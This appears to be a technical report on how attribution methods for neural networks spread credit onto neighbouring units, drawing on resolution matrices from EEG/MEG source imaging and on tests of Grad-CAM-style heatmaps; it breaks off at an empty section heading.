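# How attribution methods for neural networks spread credit across neighbouring internal features

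## Attribution scores and what it means for two units to be near

An attribution method gives each part of a neural network, or each part of its input, a number for how much that part contributed to a particular output. A familiar example is a heatmap over a photograph that a classifier has labelled "dog", with the brightest areas over the pixels that mattered most to the label. Researchers apply similar methods to the inside of the network. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the scoring of inputs, training examples and internal components as a single problem, because all three use the same techniques (perturbing something and measuring the output, taking gradients, fitting a linear approximation). In this report, a unit is an internal component of any size, such as one position in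 an image network's feature map, one neuron, one attention head, the output of a whole layer, or a feature extracted from the network's activity.

An attribution method takes a network, an input, a single number computed from the output (such as how strongly the network favours "dog" over "cat"), and nearly always a reference to compare against, such as a blank image or a second input. It returns one score per unit. The reference is easy to forget but matters a good deal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that score inputs and concludes that they all make assumptions, for example about what it means for a feature to be absent. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A score of 0.4 for unit 12 therefore means little unless the method and the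 reference are also reported.

Researchers score a network's internal units because scores on the input show only which parts of it influence the output. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, input scores leave open how the network processes these parts. Two language models could both depend on the word "Eiffel" and process it quite differently. Mechanistic interpretability studies this processing. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand, and they list finding the components responsible for a given feature among its standard tasks.

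Locating the components behind a behaviour also has practical uses. An engineer can correct an error by editing only the weights that hold it, which takes far less compute than retraining. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, for instance to push its outputs towards truthfulness. An auditor may want to know which components contributed to a biased output. Zhang and colleagues describe all of these as applications of attribution. In each case, if the attribution gives the wrong location, people end up changing or examining parts that had nothing to do with the behaviour.

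### How a unit gets its score

An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a unit produces on a given input. The gradient at that unit is the rate at which the chosen output changes when the activation changes slightly. Ablation instead removes the activation, or replaces it with a neutral value such as zero or its average, and measures how much the output changes.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a network with its value from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023) explain the method in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* using two prompts. The experimenter runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and records the output. The experimenter then repeats the Colosseum run, but overwrites one unit's activation with the stored value from the Eiffel run. If this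 changes the output to "Paris", that unit probably carries something important to the answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the effect on the difference between the model's raw scores for "Paris" and "Rome", rescaled so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

The drawback is cost. Exact patching takes a separate run for every unit on every prompt, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) spells out, and a large model may have billions of units. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate:

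score of a unit = gradient at the unit × change in its activation between the two prompts

If a unit's activation is a list of numbers, the method multiplies entry by entry and adds the results. According to *AtP* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass yield an estimate for every unit at once on a given pair of prompts. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that, in practice, researchers screen every unit with this estimate, which takes little compute, and keep exact patching for a short list.

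For example, if a neuron's activation is 0.2 on the Colosseum prompt and 1.2 on the Eiffel prompt, and the gradient of "Paris minus Rome" at that neuron is 0.5, its score is (1.2 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.5. Another neuron's activation might rise by 3 between the prompts, but if its gradient is zero, its score is zero because, by this estimate, the change does not affect the answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about grammar. Many neurons may respond to whether a noun is singular or plural, but a neuron scores highly only if its signal also affects the choice of verb. The score assumes that the output changes in a straight line as the activation moves from one value to the other, so it can be wrong where the network's response curves.

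### Units inside a language model

Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on every position separately. Heads and MLPs all add their outputs to a running total known as the residual stream. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, with some detail left out, the state after layer ℓ is

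h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added),

where h_0 is the initial encoding of the tokens. A layer's own contribution is then the state after it minus the state before it, which is how *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) defines it. The distinction between a layer's contribution and the state of the stream at that layer is going to matter, because people attach scores to both.

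The activation at any one point is a long list of numbers, and single entries often make poor units because a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore take the meaningful unit to be a feature, a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that when features are rarely active, small networks trained on synthetic data store more features than they have dimensions, using directions that overlap a little. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, in which one active feature looks like several others being slightly active. It is less settled whether large language models work this way. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis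 there, and note that neurons with several unrelated meanings can arise without it.

A sparse autoencoder is the usual tool for separating such features. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, usually several times larger than d. One can then treat the dictionary entries as units and ablate, patch or score them like neurons.

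### Near in what sense?

Credit can only spill onto a neighbour if there is some sense in which units have neighbours, and there are at least four.

The plainest is position in an image. Take a network that reduces a photograph 224 pixels wide to a feature map of 7 by 7 positions, so that each position stands for a square 32 pixels across. One position falls on a dog's muzzle and the next one along falls on grass. Convolutional layers compute each position from a patch of the layer below, and the patches of adjacent positions overlap, so the grass position's activation may well depend on some muzzle pixels. (Class activation maps, the heatmaps that come from adding up weighted feature maps, live on this grid.)

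Features can also be near in direction. One of the toy models of Elhage and colleagues represents five features in two dimensions. If the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, adjacent ones are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap (the cosine of the angle) of about 0.31. When one feature is active at strength 1, a measurement along an adjacent feature's direction gives about 0.31 even though that feature is absent. The network can remove small false readings like this with a threshold, but a scoring method that simply projects onto directions may have no such filter.

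Two units can be near mainly because they are active on the same inputs, and less because their directions overlap. Barez and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders that contain several entries for the same or a similar concept, and these duplicates tend to be active together. Their review also gives a subtler example, a feature for "starts with S" and a feature for the token "short". Both descriptions are true whenever the token is "short", so it is unclear which feature should get the credit for an output that depends on the initial letter. In trained dictionaries, the general feature sometimes stays inactive and the specific one takes over part of its direction, which makes credit even harder to assign. Overlap in direction doesn't determine co-occurrence, since two perpendicular features can be active on exactly the same inputs and two overlapping ones may never be active together.

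Finally, units can be near in depth or in the sequence of tokens. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", the residual stream at "Tower" after layer 17 is the residual stream after layer 16 plus whatever layer 17 added. Anything present in the earlier state is therefore present in the later one unless layer 17 cancelled it, and a high score for one nearly guarantees a high score for the other. Scores for the layers' separate contributions need not be linked in this way, but patching overlapping groups of layers can link them. Zhang and Nanda, following earlier work on factual recall, patched five adjacent MLP layers at a time, so windows that start one layer apart share four layers. Scores at different token positions can also be linked, since attention may already have copied information from "Tower" to "is".

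Units drawn next to each other in a diagram are not necessarily near each other in the network. Heads 3 and 4 of a layer are consecutive only because of an arbitrary numbering. Shuffling the heads, or the neurons of an MLP, along with their weights would not change what the network computes. A smooth-looking bump in attribution scores across neuron numbers is therefore a coincidence, but one across image positions could be real or an artifact of the attribution method.

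### Blurred credit and shared work

Leakage is credit that a method gives to a unit that takes no part in a computation, because the unit is near one that does. It is easy to confuse with distributed computation, in which several units contribute and the credit should be spread across them. How far to trust an attribution map depends largely on telling the two apart, which is impossible from the map alone.

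Two hypothetical networks, A and B, each have five adjacent units in one row of a feature map, and each network's output is the sum of those units' contributions. In A the whole output comes from the middle unit, while in B it comes from three of the units. A is scored with a method that leaves half of each unit's credit in place and moves a quarter to each adjacent unit. B is scored with a method that makes no errors.

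| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, true contribution | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network A, score (blurring method) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Network B, true contribution | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Network B, score (exact method) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The two rows of scores are identical. Applying the same blurring method to both networks changes B's scores to roughly 0.06, 0.25, 0.38, 0.25 and 0.06, but few people would see the difference from A's on a coloured heatmap. Telling the two cases apart with confidence requires either knowing beforehand how the method spreads the credit of a single responsible unit (which is what a resolution matrix records) or intervening on the network. Ablating unit 2 leaves A's output unchanged but reduces B's by a quarter. *RACE* (2026), a work on scoring neurons in language models, cites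 evidence that later components can compensate after an ablation, so in real networks an unchanged output is weaker evidence that the unit is idle than it seems.

Statistics that summarise attribution scores are ambiguous in the same way. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) proposes an index of distributed computation, which squares each neuron's contribution, divides by the total so that the results sum to 1, takes the entropy, and divides that by its maximum, log N for N neurons. The index is 0 when one neuron does everything and 1 when all contribute equally. For the scores in the table it is about 0.54, which is correct for network B, but the true value for network A is 0. The formula measures the spread of the contributions correctly, but whether the network itself has that spread depends on where the contributions came from. The index also ignores the order of the neurons by design,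 so it discards the one clue that might have revealed the problem, which is that credit is concentrated next to a strong unit.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses a refinement of attribution patching to look for the components behind a model's preference between the short and the long term. Even the highest-scoring components each accounted for at most a fraction of a percent of the total, which the paper takes as a sign of a highly diffuse circuit. The circuit may be diffuse, but a method that locates components poorly could also spread credit thinly over many of them, and the paper itself judges its method unreliable for picking out individual components. The paper's claim about layers is better supported, because activation patching and steering pointed to overlapping layers.

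Averaging attribution scores over inputs can make units appear to share work even when no credit has leaked between them. *RACE* observes that similar average scores may come from broad contributions or from strong responses to a few inputs. If each of five units does all the work on a different fifth of the prompts, each averages 0.2, the same as if all five had contributed equally to every prompt.

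The phrase "does the work" is also ambiguous. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, warn that a module can look critical because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier modules, even though its own parameters are not where the capability mainly resides. To look for the source, they moved weights, rather than activations, from a version of a model specialised in following instructions into its base version. The candidate sources were mostly in shallow layers, with modules that gather and route the signal in the middle and modules that act on it in later layers. Whether the credit that activation patching gives to a routing module counts as leakage depends on the question being asked. If the question is which units the behaviour passes through, the credit is not leakage, because the module has a real causal effect. If the question is where training put the capability,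 the module's score is high largely because of what lies upstream, and somebody planning to edit weights would have good reason to call that leakage.

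## Measuring leakage: the resolution matrix, point spread and cross-talk

If we know how a scoring method spreads the credit of a single responsible unit, we have a good chance of telling networks A and B apart. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they locate brain activity from outside the head, and they have developed ways to measure the spread. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) records magnetic fields near it. Both have at most a few hundred sensors for thousands of possible sources in the cortex. Different patterns of activity can produce identical readings, so every method of inferring the sources needs extra assumptions, and the common linear methods produce a blurred picture. Neuroscientists call this blur leakage.

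The idea behind the measurement comes from geophysics, where Backus and Gilbert studied in 1968 what surface data can reveal about the Earth's interior. According to Minkoff (1996), in *A computationally feasible approximate resolution matrix for seismic inverse problems*, they explained that such data often cannot fix a property at a single point but may still fix an average of it. *Spectral reconstruction in NRQCD via the Backus-Gilbert method* (2021), which applies the technique in particle physics, gives the estimate in this form:

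estimate at x₀ = ∫ A(x, x₀) × truth(x) dx

The function A gives the weight of each point x in the estimate for x₀. Ideally, A would be a spike at x₀ and zero everywhere else. In practice it has some width, which is the resolution.

### The matrix between truth and estimate

Hauk, Stenroos and Treder (2022), in *Towards an objective evaluation of EEG/MEG source estimation methods*, set out the version that brain researchers use. Let s be the list of true source strengths, one for each location on the cortex, and d the list of sensor readings. Then

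d = Ls + e,

where e is noise and L is the forward operator, a matrix whose column i holds the readings that source i would produce at strength 1. A linear method estimates the sources by multiplying the readings by a second matrix K, the inverse operator:

ŝ = Kd = KLs + Ke = Rs + Ke

The product R = KL is the resolution matrix. If R had ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the estimate would equal the truth, apart from noise. R can't have that form when sources outnumber sensors, and Hauk and colleagues had 376 sensors and 8,196 sources.

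Column i of R is the point-spread function of source i, the map that results when source i alone is active at strength 1. Row i is the cross-talk function of location i, which gives the amount each source would add to the estimate there. A researcher who plants a known cause and looks at the resulting map is measuring a column, but one who wants to know what produced a high value at one place on a map needs the row for that place. Hauk and colleagues note that comparisons of methods use point spread more often than cross-talk, although most people who read a finished map need cross-talk. The same calculation gives both, and MNE-Python, a package for EEG and MEG data, has a function that computes the whole matrix.

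### Peak error and spread

With thousands of rows and columns, nobody can inspect them all, so researchers reduce each one to a few numbers. Peak localisation error is the distance between the true location of source i and the highest point of its point-spread (or cross-talk) function. Spatial deviation measures how far the function extends around that highest point. If a_j is the value at location j, then

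spatial deviation = √( Σ_j a_j² × (distance from j to the peak)² ÷ Σ_j a_j² ).

Hauk and colleagues computed both for the head shapes and sensor layouts of 16 people. Minimum-norm estimation, the basic method in their comparison, picks the solution with the least total activity. It tends to place deep sources too close to the sensors, and the next four methods in the table are meant to correct this by reweighting its sources or rescaling its output. A beamformer builds a separate filter for each location, and the one tested here used recordings from just before the stimulus. The values are in centimetres, averaged over the cortex.

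| Method | Point spread: peak error | Point spread: spatial deviation | Cross-talk: peak error | Cross-talk: spatial deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm estimation | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Depth-weighted minimum norm | 0.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| dSPM | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| sLORETA | 0 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| eLORETA | 0 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Beamformer | 0 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.3 |

The point-spread functions of sLORETA and eLORETA are about as wide as the basic method's, and the beamformer's are much wider. None of the three has better cross-talk than the basic method, although all three look perfect in the first column of results. Accuracy also depends strongly on depth, which the averages don't show. The basic method's peaks are roughly right near the surface but can be more than 5 cm off in the Sylvian fissure, a deep fold at the side of the brain. Cross-talk there has the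 same problem for all of the first five methods, so a high estimate for a deep location may come from activity nearer the surface.

Researchers can choose K, but the physics of the head and the position of the sensors fix L. Every cross-talk function is a weighted sum of the rows of L, so if no such sum peaks at a deep location, no choice of K will produce a cross-talk function that does. Point-spread functions are easier to reshape, though with m sensors at most m of them can be well shaped. Because K affects both kinds of function, improving one kind usually makes the other somewhat worse.

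### Correcting the peak without correcting the blur

A matrix for three units in a row shows how a method can get the peak right and still blur badly.

| | Unit 1 responsible | Unit 2 responsible | Unit 3 responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of unit 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Score of unit 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Score of unit 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

When only unit 2 contributes to the output, the scores are (0.9, 0.6, 0.9), so the two idle units score higher than unit 2. An obvious fix is to divide each row by its diagonal entry, so that each unit's score is 1 when it alone contributes. Rows 1 and 3 stay the same, and row 2 becomes (0.5, 1, 0.5). Column 2 is now (0.9, 1, 0.9), which correctly peaks at unit 2.

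Column 2 is still spread very widely, with a spatial deviation of about 0.79 units, compared with 0.82 for three equal scores. The division has also made the other two columns worse. Unit 2 now receives 0.5 instead of 0.3 when one of its neighbours is responsible, which raises the spatial deviation of those columns from 0.34 to 0.48. The shape of each row has not changed, so if all three units are active, half of unit 2's score still comes from its neighbours.

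Hauk, Wakeman and Henson (2011), in *Comparison of noise-normalized minimum norm estimates for MEG analysis*, showed that this is a general property. dSPM and sLORETA multiply each row of the basic method's resolution matrix by a constant, which can move the peaks of the columns but doesn't change the relative sizes of the entries within a row. The same is true of standardising attribution scores unit by unit, for example by dividing each neuron's score by its typical size. This may rank the responsible neuron first, but it can't make any neuron's score more specific to that neuron.

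sLORETA actually divides by the square root of the diagonal entry, and the difference matters. The basic method's matrix is symmetric, and none of its entries R_ij exceeds √(R_ii × R_jj) in size. After one divides row i by √R_ii, no entry in column j can therefore exceed √R_jj, which is exactly the value in row j, so the peak is always right. The three-unit matrix isn't symmetric, and the square root would leave its column 2 at about (0.9, 0.77, 0.9). Dividing by the full diagonal entry works in the example only because each row already peaks at its own unit, which is precisely what fails for deep sources in the brain.

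In the same 2011 comparison, Hauk and colleagues simulated a source in the insula, an area folded deep inside the cortex. Minimum-norm estimation put the peak about 3 cm away. dSPM and sLORETA put it in the right area but also produced other peaks of almost the same height far away, which the researchers call "ghost sources". With minimum-norm estimation, the insula source had about a fiftieth of the overall amplitude of a source at the back of the head. With the two normalised methods, it had about a twentieth. A source with a small column is easy to miss when a stronger one is active, so a column's overall size is worth recording along with its peak and spread.

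Correct peaks for single causes are also a poor guide to what happens when two causes act together. Suppose units 1 and 3 in the example are both responsible and unit 2 is idle. A linear method gives the sum of columns 1 and 3, which is (1.1, 0.6, 1.1) in the original matrix and (1.1, 1, 1.1) after the division. The division, which gave unit 2 the most credit when it was responsible, now gives it nearly as much credit as each of the other two even though it is idle.

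Grave de Peralta, Hauk and Gonzalez (2009), in *The Neuroelectromagnetic Inverse Problem and the Zero Dipole Localization Error*, used a deliberately trivial method to show that locating single sources correctly does not mean a method can reconstruct several at once. The method rescales each source's pattern of sensor readings to length 1 and scores every source by how closely its pattern matches the recording. The entries of the resolution matrix R are then correlations between patterns, with 1 on the diagonal and smaller values elsewhere, so any source active alone is given the right location and exactly the right strength. This works even with two sensors and twelve possible sources, a set-up nobody would trust to separate several sources, but when two sources are active, spurious activity ruins the reconstruction. *EEG/MEG Source Imaging* similarly warns that correct peaks for single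 sources don't imply correct results for combinations, because linear methods usually get the relative strengths wrong. Projecting a network's activations onto feature directions of length 1 is the same calculation as the trivial method, with the overlap matrix of those directions as R.

### Building the matrix for a network

No published study appears to compute a full resolution matrix for a method that scores units inside a neural network. The procedure described here is adapted from neuroscience and is not established practice.

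The closest model is the empirical resolution matrix of Samuelsson, Peled and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial fidelity of MEG/EEG source estimates*, who needed a test that would also work for non-linear methods, where no matrix K exists. They divided the cortex into 1,000 patches, simulated activity in one patch at a time, added real recordings of people at rest as background, and ran the estimation method on the result. The estimated strengths in all 1,000 patches then filled one column. For an attribution method the steps would be:

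1. Choose n units, preferably from one layer, together with an output, a reference and an input. If some units feed into others, a unit upstream of the responsible one has a real effect, and its credit isn't plainly leakage.
2. Make unit i solely responsible with unit strength. One way is to replace the later part of the network with a readout that depends on unit i alone, and scale the readout so that ablating the unit lowers the output by exactly 1. In a synthetic network with known features, one can instead switch on only feature i.
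3. Run the attribution method with the settings it would have in ordinary use, and write the scores of all n units into column i.
4. Repeat for every unit, then compute peak error and spatial deviation for the rows as well as the columns, using the absolute values of the scores if some are negative.

For a feature map of 7 by 7 positions, this takes 49 runs. Samuelsson and colleagues checked that their simulation, without noise, reproduced R = KL for a linear method. A purely linear network would allow the same check here, since its matrix can be worked out by hand. Testing a responsible unit on an ordinary photograph, rather than a blank one, would be the counterpart of their background recordings. They found that accuracy depended strongly on how far the signal stood out from the background, so results from blank inputs alone may well overstate accuracy.

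The leakage that can appear depends on how the experimenter makes a unit responsible for the output. If the readout uses only one unit, every other neuron in that layer has zero gradient and therefore a zero attribution-patching score, so the matrix is diagonal. This result is correct for that readout, but it doesn't measure errors that arise when units interact in the layers the readout replaced. The procedure is more informative for methods that pool information across units. An experimenter can keep the later layers in place by using a network with a hand-built circuit instead.

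### What to use for distance

Peak error and spatial deviation both need a distance between units, and the appropriate one depends on the sense in which units are near.

For image positions, distance is measured on the grid. On the 7 by 7 feature map of the dog photograph, an error of one position equals 32 pixels, although the effective receptive field (the part of the image that noticeably influences a position) may be wider.

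The angle between feature directions is a natural measure of how close they are, but it can disagree with other reasonable measures. In the toy model with five features in two dimensions, adjacent directions have a cosine of 0.31, while those two steps apart are at 144 degrees and have a cosine of −0.81. The adjacent directions are closer by angle, but those two steps apart are closer by absolute cosine. Ignoring the sign has caused trouble in practice. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of sparse autoencoders, matched dictionary entries to known features by absolute cosine. Its first steering code then always pushed the matched entry in the positive direction, even when the entry pointed the opposite way from the feature.

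For co-occurrence, the distance between two features should be based on their activity, such as the fraction of inputs where only one is active, among those where at least one is. Two features that are always active together are then at distance 0, whatever their directions. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) examines whether statistics that take little compute, including the geometry of a feature's direction and its pattern of co-activation, can predict how far the side effects of steering it will spread. If they can, that would be a reason to prefer such statistics as distances, because they would track where effects go.

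Counting layers or tokens gives only a rough measure of distance. Attention can move information across fifty tokens in one step, so the number of steps along the network's connections may be more meaningful than the number of tokens between two positions. Where the order of units is arbitrary, as with the numbering of heads or neurons, peak error and spatial deviation are meaningless unless distance is defined some other way. Without such a definition, one can still measure the share of each column that falls on the diagonal, which shows how much credit leaks but not where it goes.

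### Where one matrix is not enough

The n columns of a resolution matrix describe every combination of causes only if the method is linear, meaning that the map for two causes together is the sum of their separate maps. Hauk and colleagues caution that for a non-linear method the matrix applies only to the situation in which it was measured. This is partly true even of a beamformer, which is linear once built, because its filters depend on the recordings. Similarly, an attribution patching score is proportional to the change in activation for a fixed gradient, but the gradient depends on the input, so each input can have a different matrix.

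One answer is to measure many matrices and average them. The neuroscience paper *Time-Lagged Multidimensional Pattern Connectivity (TL-MDPC)* does something like this for leakage among six brain regions, simulating 100 uneven activity patterns for each point-spread function and averaging the absolute leakage. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative leakage from cancelling. If unit 2 wrongly receives 0.4 on half the inputs and −0.4 on the other half, the signed average is zero. Averaging can also create a blur that no single input has. If a method moves all the credit one position left on some inputs and one position right on others, the average column has two peaks, though each map has one sharp peak in the wrong place. It is safer to compute peak error and spread for each input, then average them.

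Pairs of causes also need testing, because some effects appear only when two units are active together. If an output is the product of two activations, each normally 1 with a neutral value of 0, it is 1 when both units are active and 0 when only one is. Experiments that activate one unit at a time would therefore find no contribution from either. A direct check is to make units i and j responsible together, record all the scores, and subtract columns i and j of the resolution matrix from them. Any remainder is an effect that the matrix can't predict. Testing all 1,176 pairs of the 49 positions in a small feature map is manageable, but large sets of units would require sampling, perhaps mostly of nearby pairs.

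Studies of brain damage suggest that such tests are worth the effort. These studies infer a region's function from what patients lose when a stroke destroys it, much as researchers infer the function of part of a network by ablating it, except that strokes tend to damage neighbouring regions together. *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* reports simulations on patients' lesions that treated each brain area in turn as the critical one. The standard analysis misplaced the critical site by 15.9 mm on average. In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, methods that score one region at a time credited several regions even when only one was responsible, and the errors were strongest where lesions overlapped most. When two regions were responsible, these methods again shifted the credit substantially, while methods that considered all regions jointly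 did not. Researchers who patch overlapping windows of layers create similar conditions in a network, because layers that they always change together are hard to score separately.

### Partial measures in use

Several tests of attribution methods for networks measure part of the resolution matrix. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) arranges images of different classes in a grid and measures how much of the attribution for a class falls in the right cell. This is a coarse point-spread test, with whole images in place of single positions. One version cuts the network's connections so that other cells can't influence the score, which makes any credit they receive an error. Gradient-based methods did poorly at the first layer when the network processed the whole grid, but were nearly perfect when the cells were disconnected. Their poor result on the intact grid may therefore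 partly reflect real influence from the other cells.

Another approach compares attribution scores with the effects of exhaustive interventions. *FlyHack* (2026) replaces each connection in turn in models of a fly's visual system, then compares the effects with the scores from two gradient-based methods, integrated gradients and a version of attribution patching for connections. It examines the 20 connections with the largest measured effects for each of 20 combinations of model and behaviour. Even with attribution and intervention matched, integrated gradients left 127 of these connections out of its top 40, and attribution patching left 72 out of its own. These misses are serious, but rank-based scores can't show whether the lost credit went to neighbouring connections or unrelated ones.

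The sparse autoencoder audit is closer to a point-spread function. It presents inputs on which only one known feature is active, removes the matching dictionary entry, and compares the drop in that feature's output with the average change in all the others. *RAVEL* (2024) makes a similar comparison in language models, using attributes of an entity, such as a city's country and continent. One score measures whether an intervention changes the intended attribute, and another measures whether it leaves the others unchanged. *RAVEL* also notes that a model may not store two attributes separately. In that case, no method could score perfectly on both measures, and an imperfect score partly reflects the model.

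*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, contains something close to a full matrix. For each concept, it ablates the dictionary entries that matter most for that concept, then measures how much the accuracy of every concept's classifier changes. The final score is the average change on the diagonal minus the average change off it. This score is the same whether the off-diagonal changes are 0.4 in one closely related concept or 0.1 in each of four unrelated ones, but the underlying table shows the difference. The table's entries for a single classifier also show how much each ablation affects it, which is a cross-talk function at the level of concepts.

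## Neighbouring image positions: class activation maps

Positions in an image network's feature map are a good place to start looking for leakage because the distance between them is obvious. People usually score these positions with a class activation map, the weighted sum of feature maps mentioned earlier. Each feature map responds to a different visual pattern, so for the dog photograph one map might be high over fur and another over grass. A map's weight is meant to reflect its importance for a class.

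The original method, CAM, works only with networks that end by averaging each feature map over all its positions (global average pooling) and passing the averages to one linear layer. The importance of a map is its weight in that layer. Grad-CAM, the best-known successor, calculates importance from gradients instead, so it works with other networks too.

### From feature maps to a heatmap

Grad-CAM has six steps:

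1. Run the network on the photograph and keep the feature maps of one convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score at every position of every map.
3. Average each map's gradients over all its positions, which leaves one weight per map.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together.
5. Replace negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph.

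Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, write the first five steps as a formula. If y is the class score and B_v(p) is the activation of map v at position p, then

score of position p = ReLU( Σ_v α_v × B_v(p) ), where α_v is the average of ∂y/∂B_v(q) over all positions q.

Step 3 causes the problem because averaging the gradients discards where in the map they were high. Suppose a feature map has two positions, both with activation 1, and the output equals 4 times the first activation. The gradients are 4 and 0, so their average is 2, and Grad-CAM gives both positions a score of 2, even though the second has no effect on the output. If the second activation were 3, the scores would be 2 and 6, and the second position would get three times as much credit as the first.

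A variant called HiResCAM leaves out the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient. In the first example this gives (4, 0), which is right.

Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients causes no error in the networks CAM was designed for. These networks pool their last feature maps and apply a linear layer, so the gradient is the same at every position of a map and averaging doesn't change it. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore agree at the last layer, apart from a constant factor. Averaging causes errors in Grad-CAM only when the later layers treat some positions differently from others.

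When Grad-CAM misplaces credit, the credit can land far from the position that affects the output. Suppose all 49 positions of a 7 by 7 map have activation 1 and only one of them affects the output. Grad-CAM gives each position 1/49 of the credit, so the point-spread function is flat. With uneven activations, the credit follows the activations. The result often looks like a blur around the object because, for example, dog features tend to be active on and around the dog.

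### Credit in a region the network cannot use

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that Grad-CAM can be expected to highlight parts of an image that have no influence on the output. Their theorem concerns a small network with one convolutional layer of V filters, a ReLU, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each block, and one linear layer. They set to zero every weight that connects the linear layer to the lower half of the maps. The filters and the remaining weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², as they would be before training. If V is greater than 20, then for any position

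expected score ≥ (V − 20)/√V × √(h′w′/16π) × τ²/(hw) × ‖m‖.

Here h and w are the height and width of the maps before pooling, h′ and w′ are their height and width after pooling, and ‖m‖ is the brightness of the image patch that the position covers (the square root of its summed squared pixel values). The bound is positive for any patch that isn't all black. It has the same form in both halves of the image, so it doesn't depend on whether the network can use a position.

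The expected score is positive because of the ReLU. With random weights centred on zero, the sum in step 4 is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero and keeps positive ones, so the average is above zero. The theorem describes an average over many random networks, and in any one of them a given unusable position may well score zero. The theorem also covers only untrained networks with a single linear layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the restriction to untrained networks by citing research in which networks, under certain conditions, stay close to their initial weights during training, but they also tested a trained network.

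For this they modified VGG16, a standard image classifier. They removed its last pooling step, so that its final feature maps measured 14 by 14, and permanently set to zero the weights connecting the lower nine rows to the next layer. They then trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 87.0% of the validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask, so the masked network is still a reasonable classifier. The five connected rows also depend on pixels some way below them, so the part of the image that cannot influence the output is only the bottom 54 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, rather than nine fourteenths.

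The researchers built two sets of 100 test images, one image for each of 100 animal classes, with an animal in the usable part and another of the same class in the band. For STACK-MIX they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. The join is obvious in these, so for STACK-GEN they had an image generator draw one animal stacked on top of another, then cropped the pictures to put the lower animal mostly in the band. They measured

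100 × (size of the heatmap inside the band) ÷ (size of the whole heatmap),

where size is the square root of the sum of squared values. The correct result is 0, and a completely uniform heatmap would get about 49.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
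| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Because the measure uses squares, Grad-CAM's 22.7 means that about 5% of the heatmap's total squared value lies in the band. That is less alarming than 22.7 sounds, but the measure is also lenient. It ignores credit between about pixel row 81, where the disconnected positions start, and row 170, where the band starts, even though those positions have no effect on the output.

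Ablation-CAM uses no gradients. It removes each feature map in turn and takes the map's weight from the drop in the class score. The weight is a fair measure of what the whole map contributes, but intervening on a whole map can't show which positions in it mattered. Ablation-CAM applies the weight to every position anyway, including the disconnected ones, so it has the same flaw as Grad-CAM.

The test is deliberately hard because the second animal strongly activates the right class's features where the network can't use them. An ordinary photograph with grass at the bottom would probably give lower scores, but photographs with two animals of the same kind are fairly common.

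HiResCAM gets a perfect score because the gradients at the disconnected positions are zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out, however, that its heatmaps are blank over the lower 61% of the image, although the network ignores only 24%. The blank area therefore includes pixels that affect the output. The error comes from treating a position as if it depended only on the pixels directly beneath it, not from HiResCAM's scores for the 196 positions.

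### How much of the image one position covers

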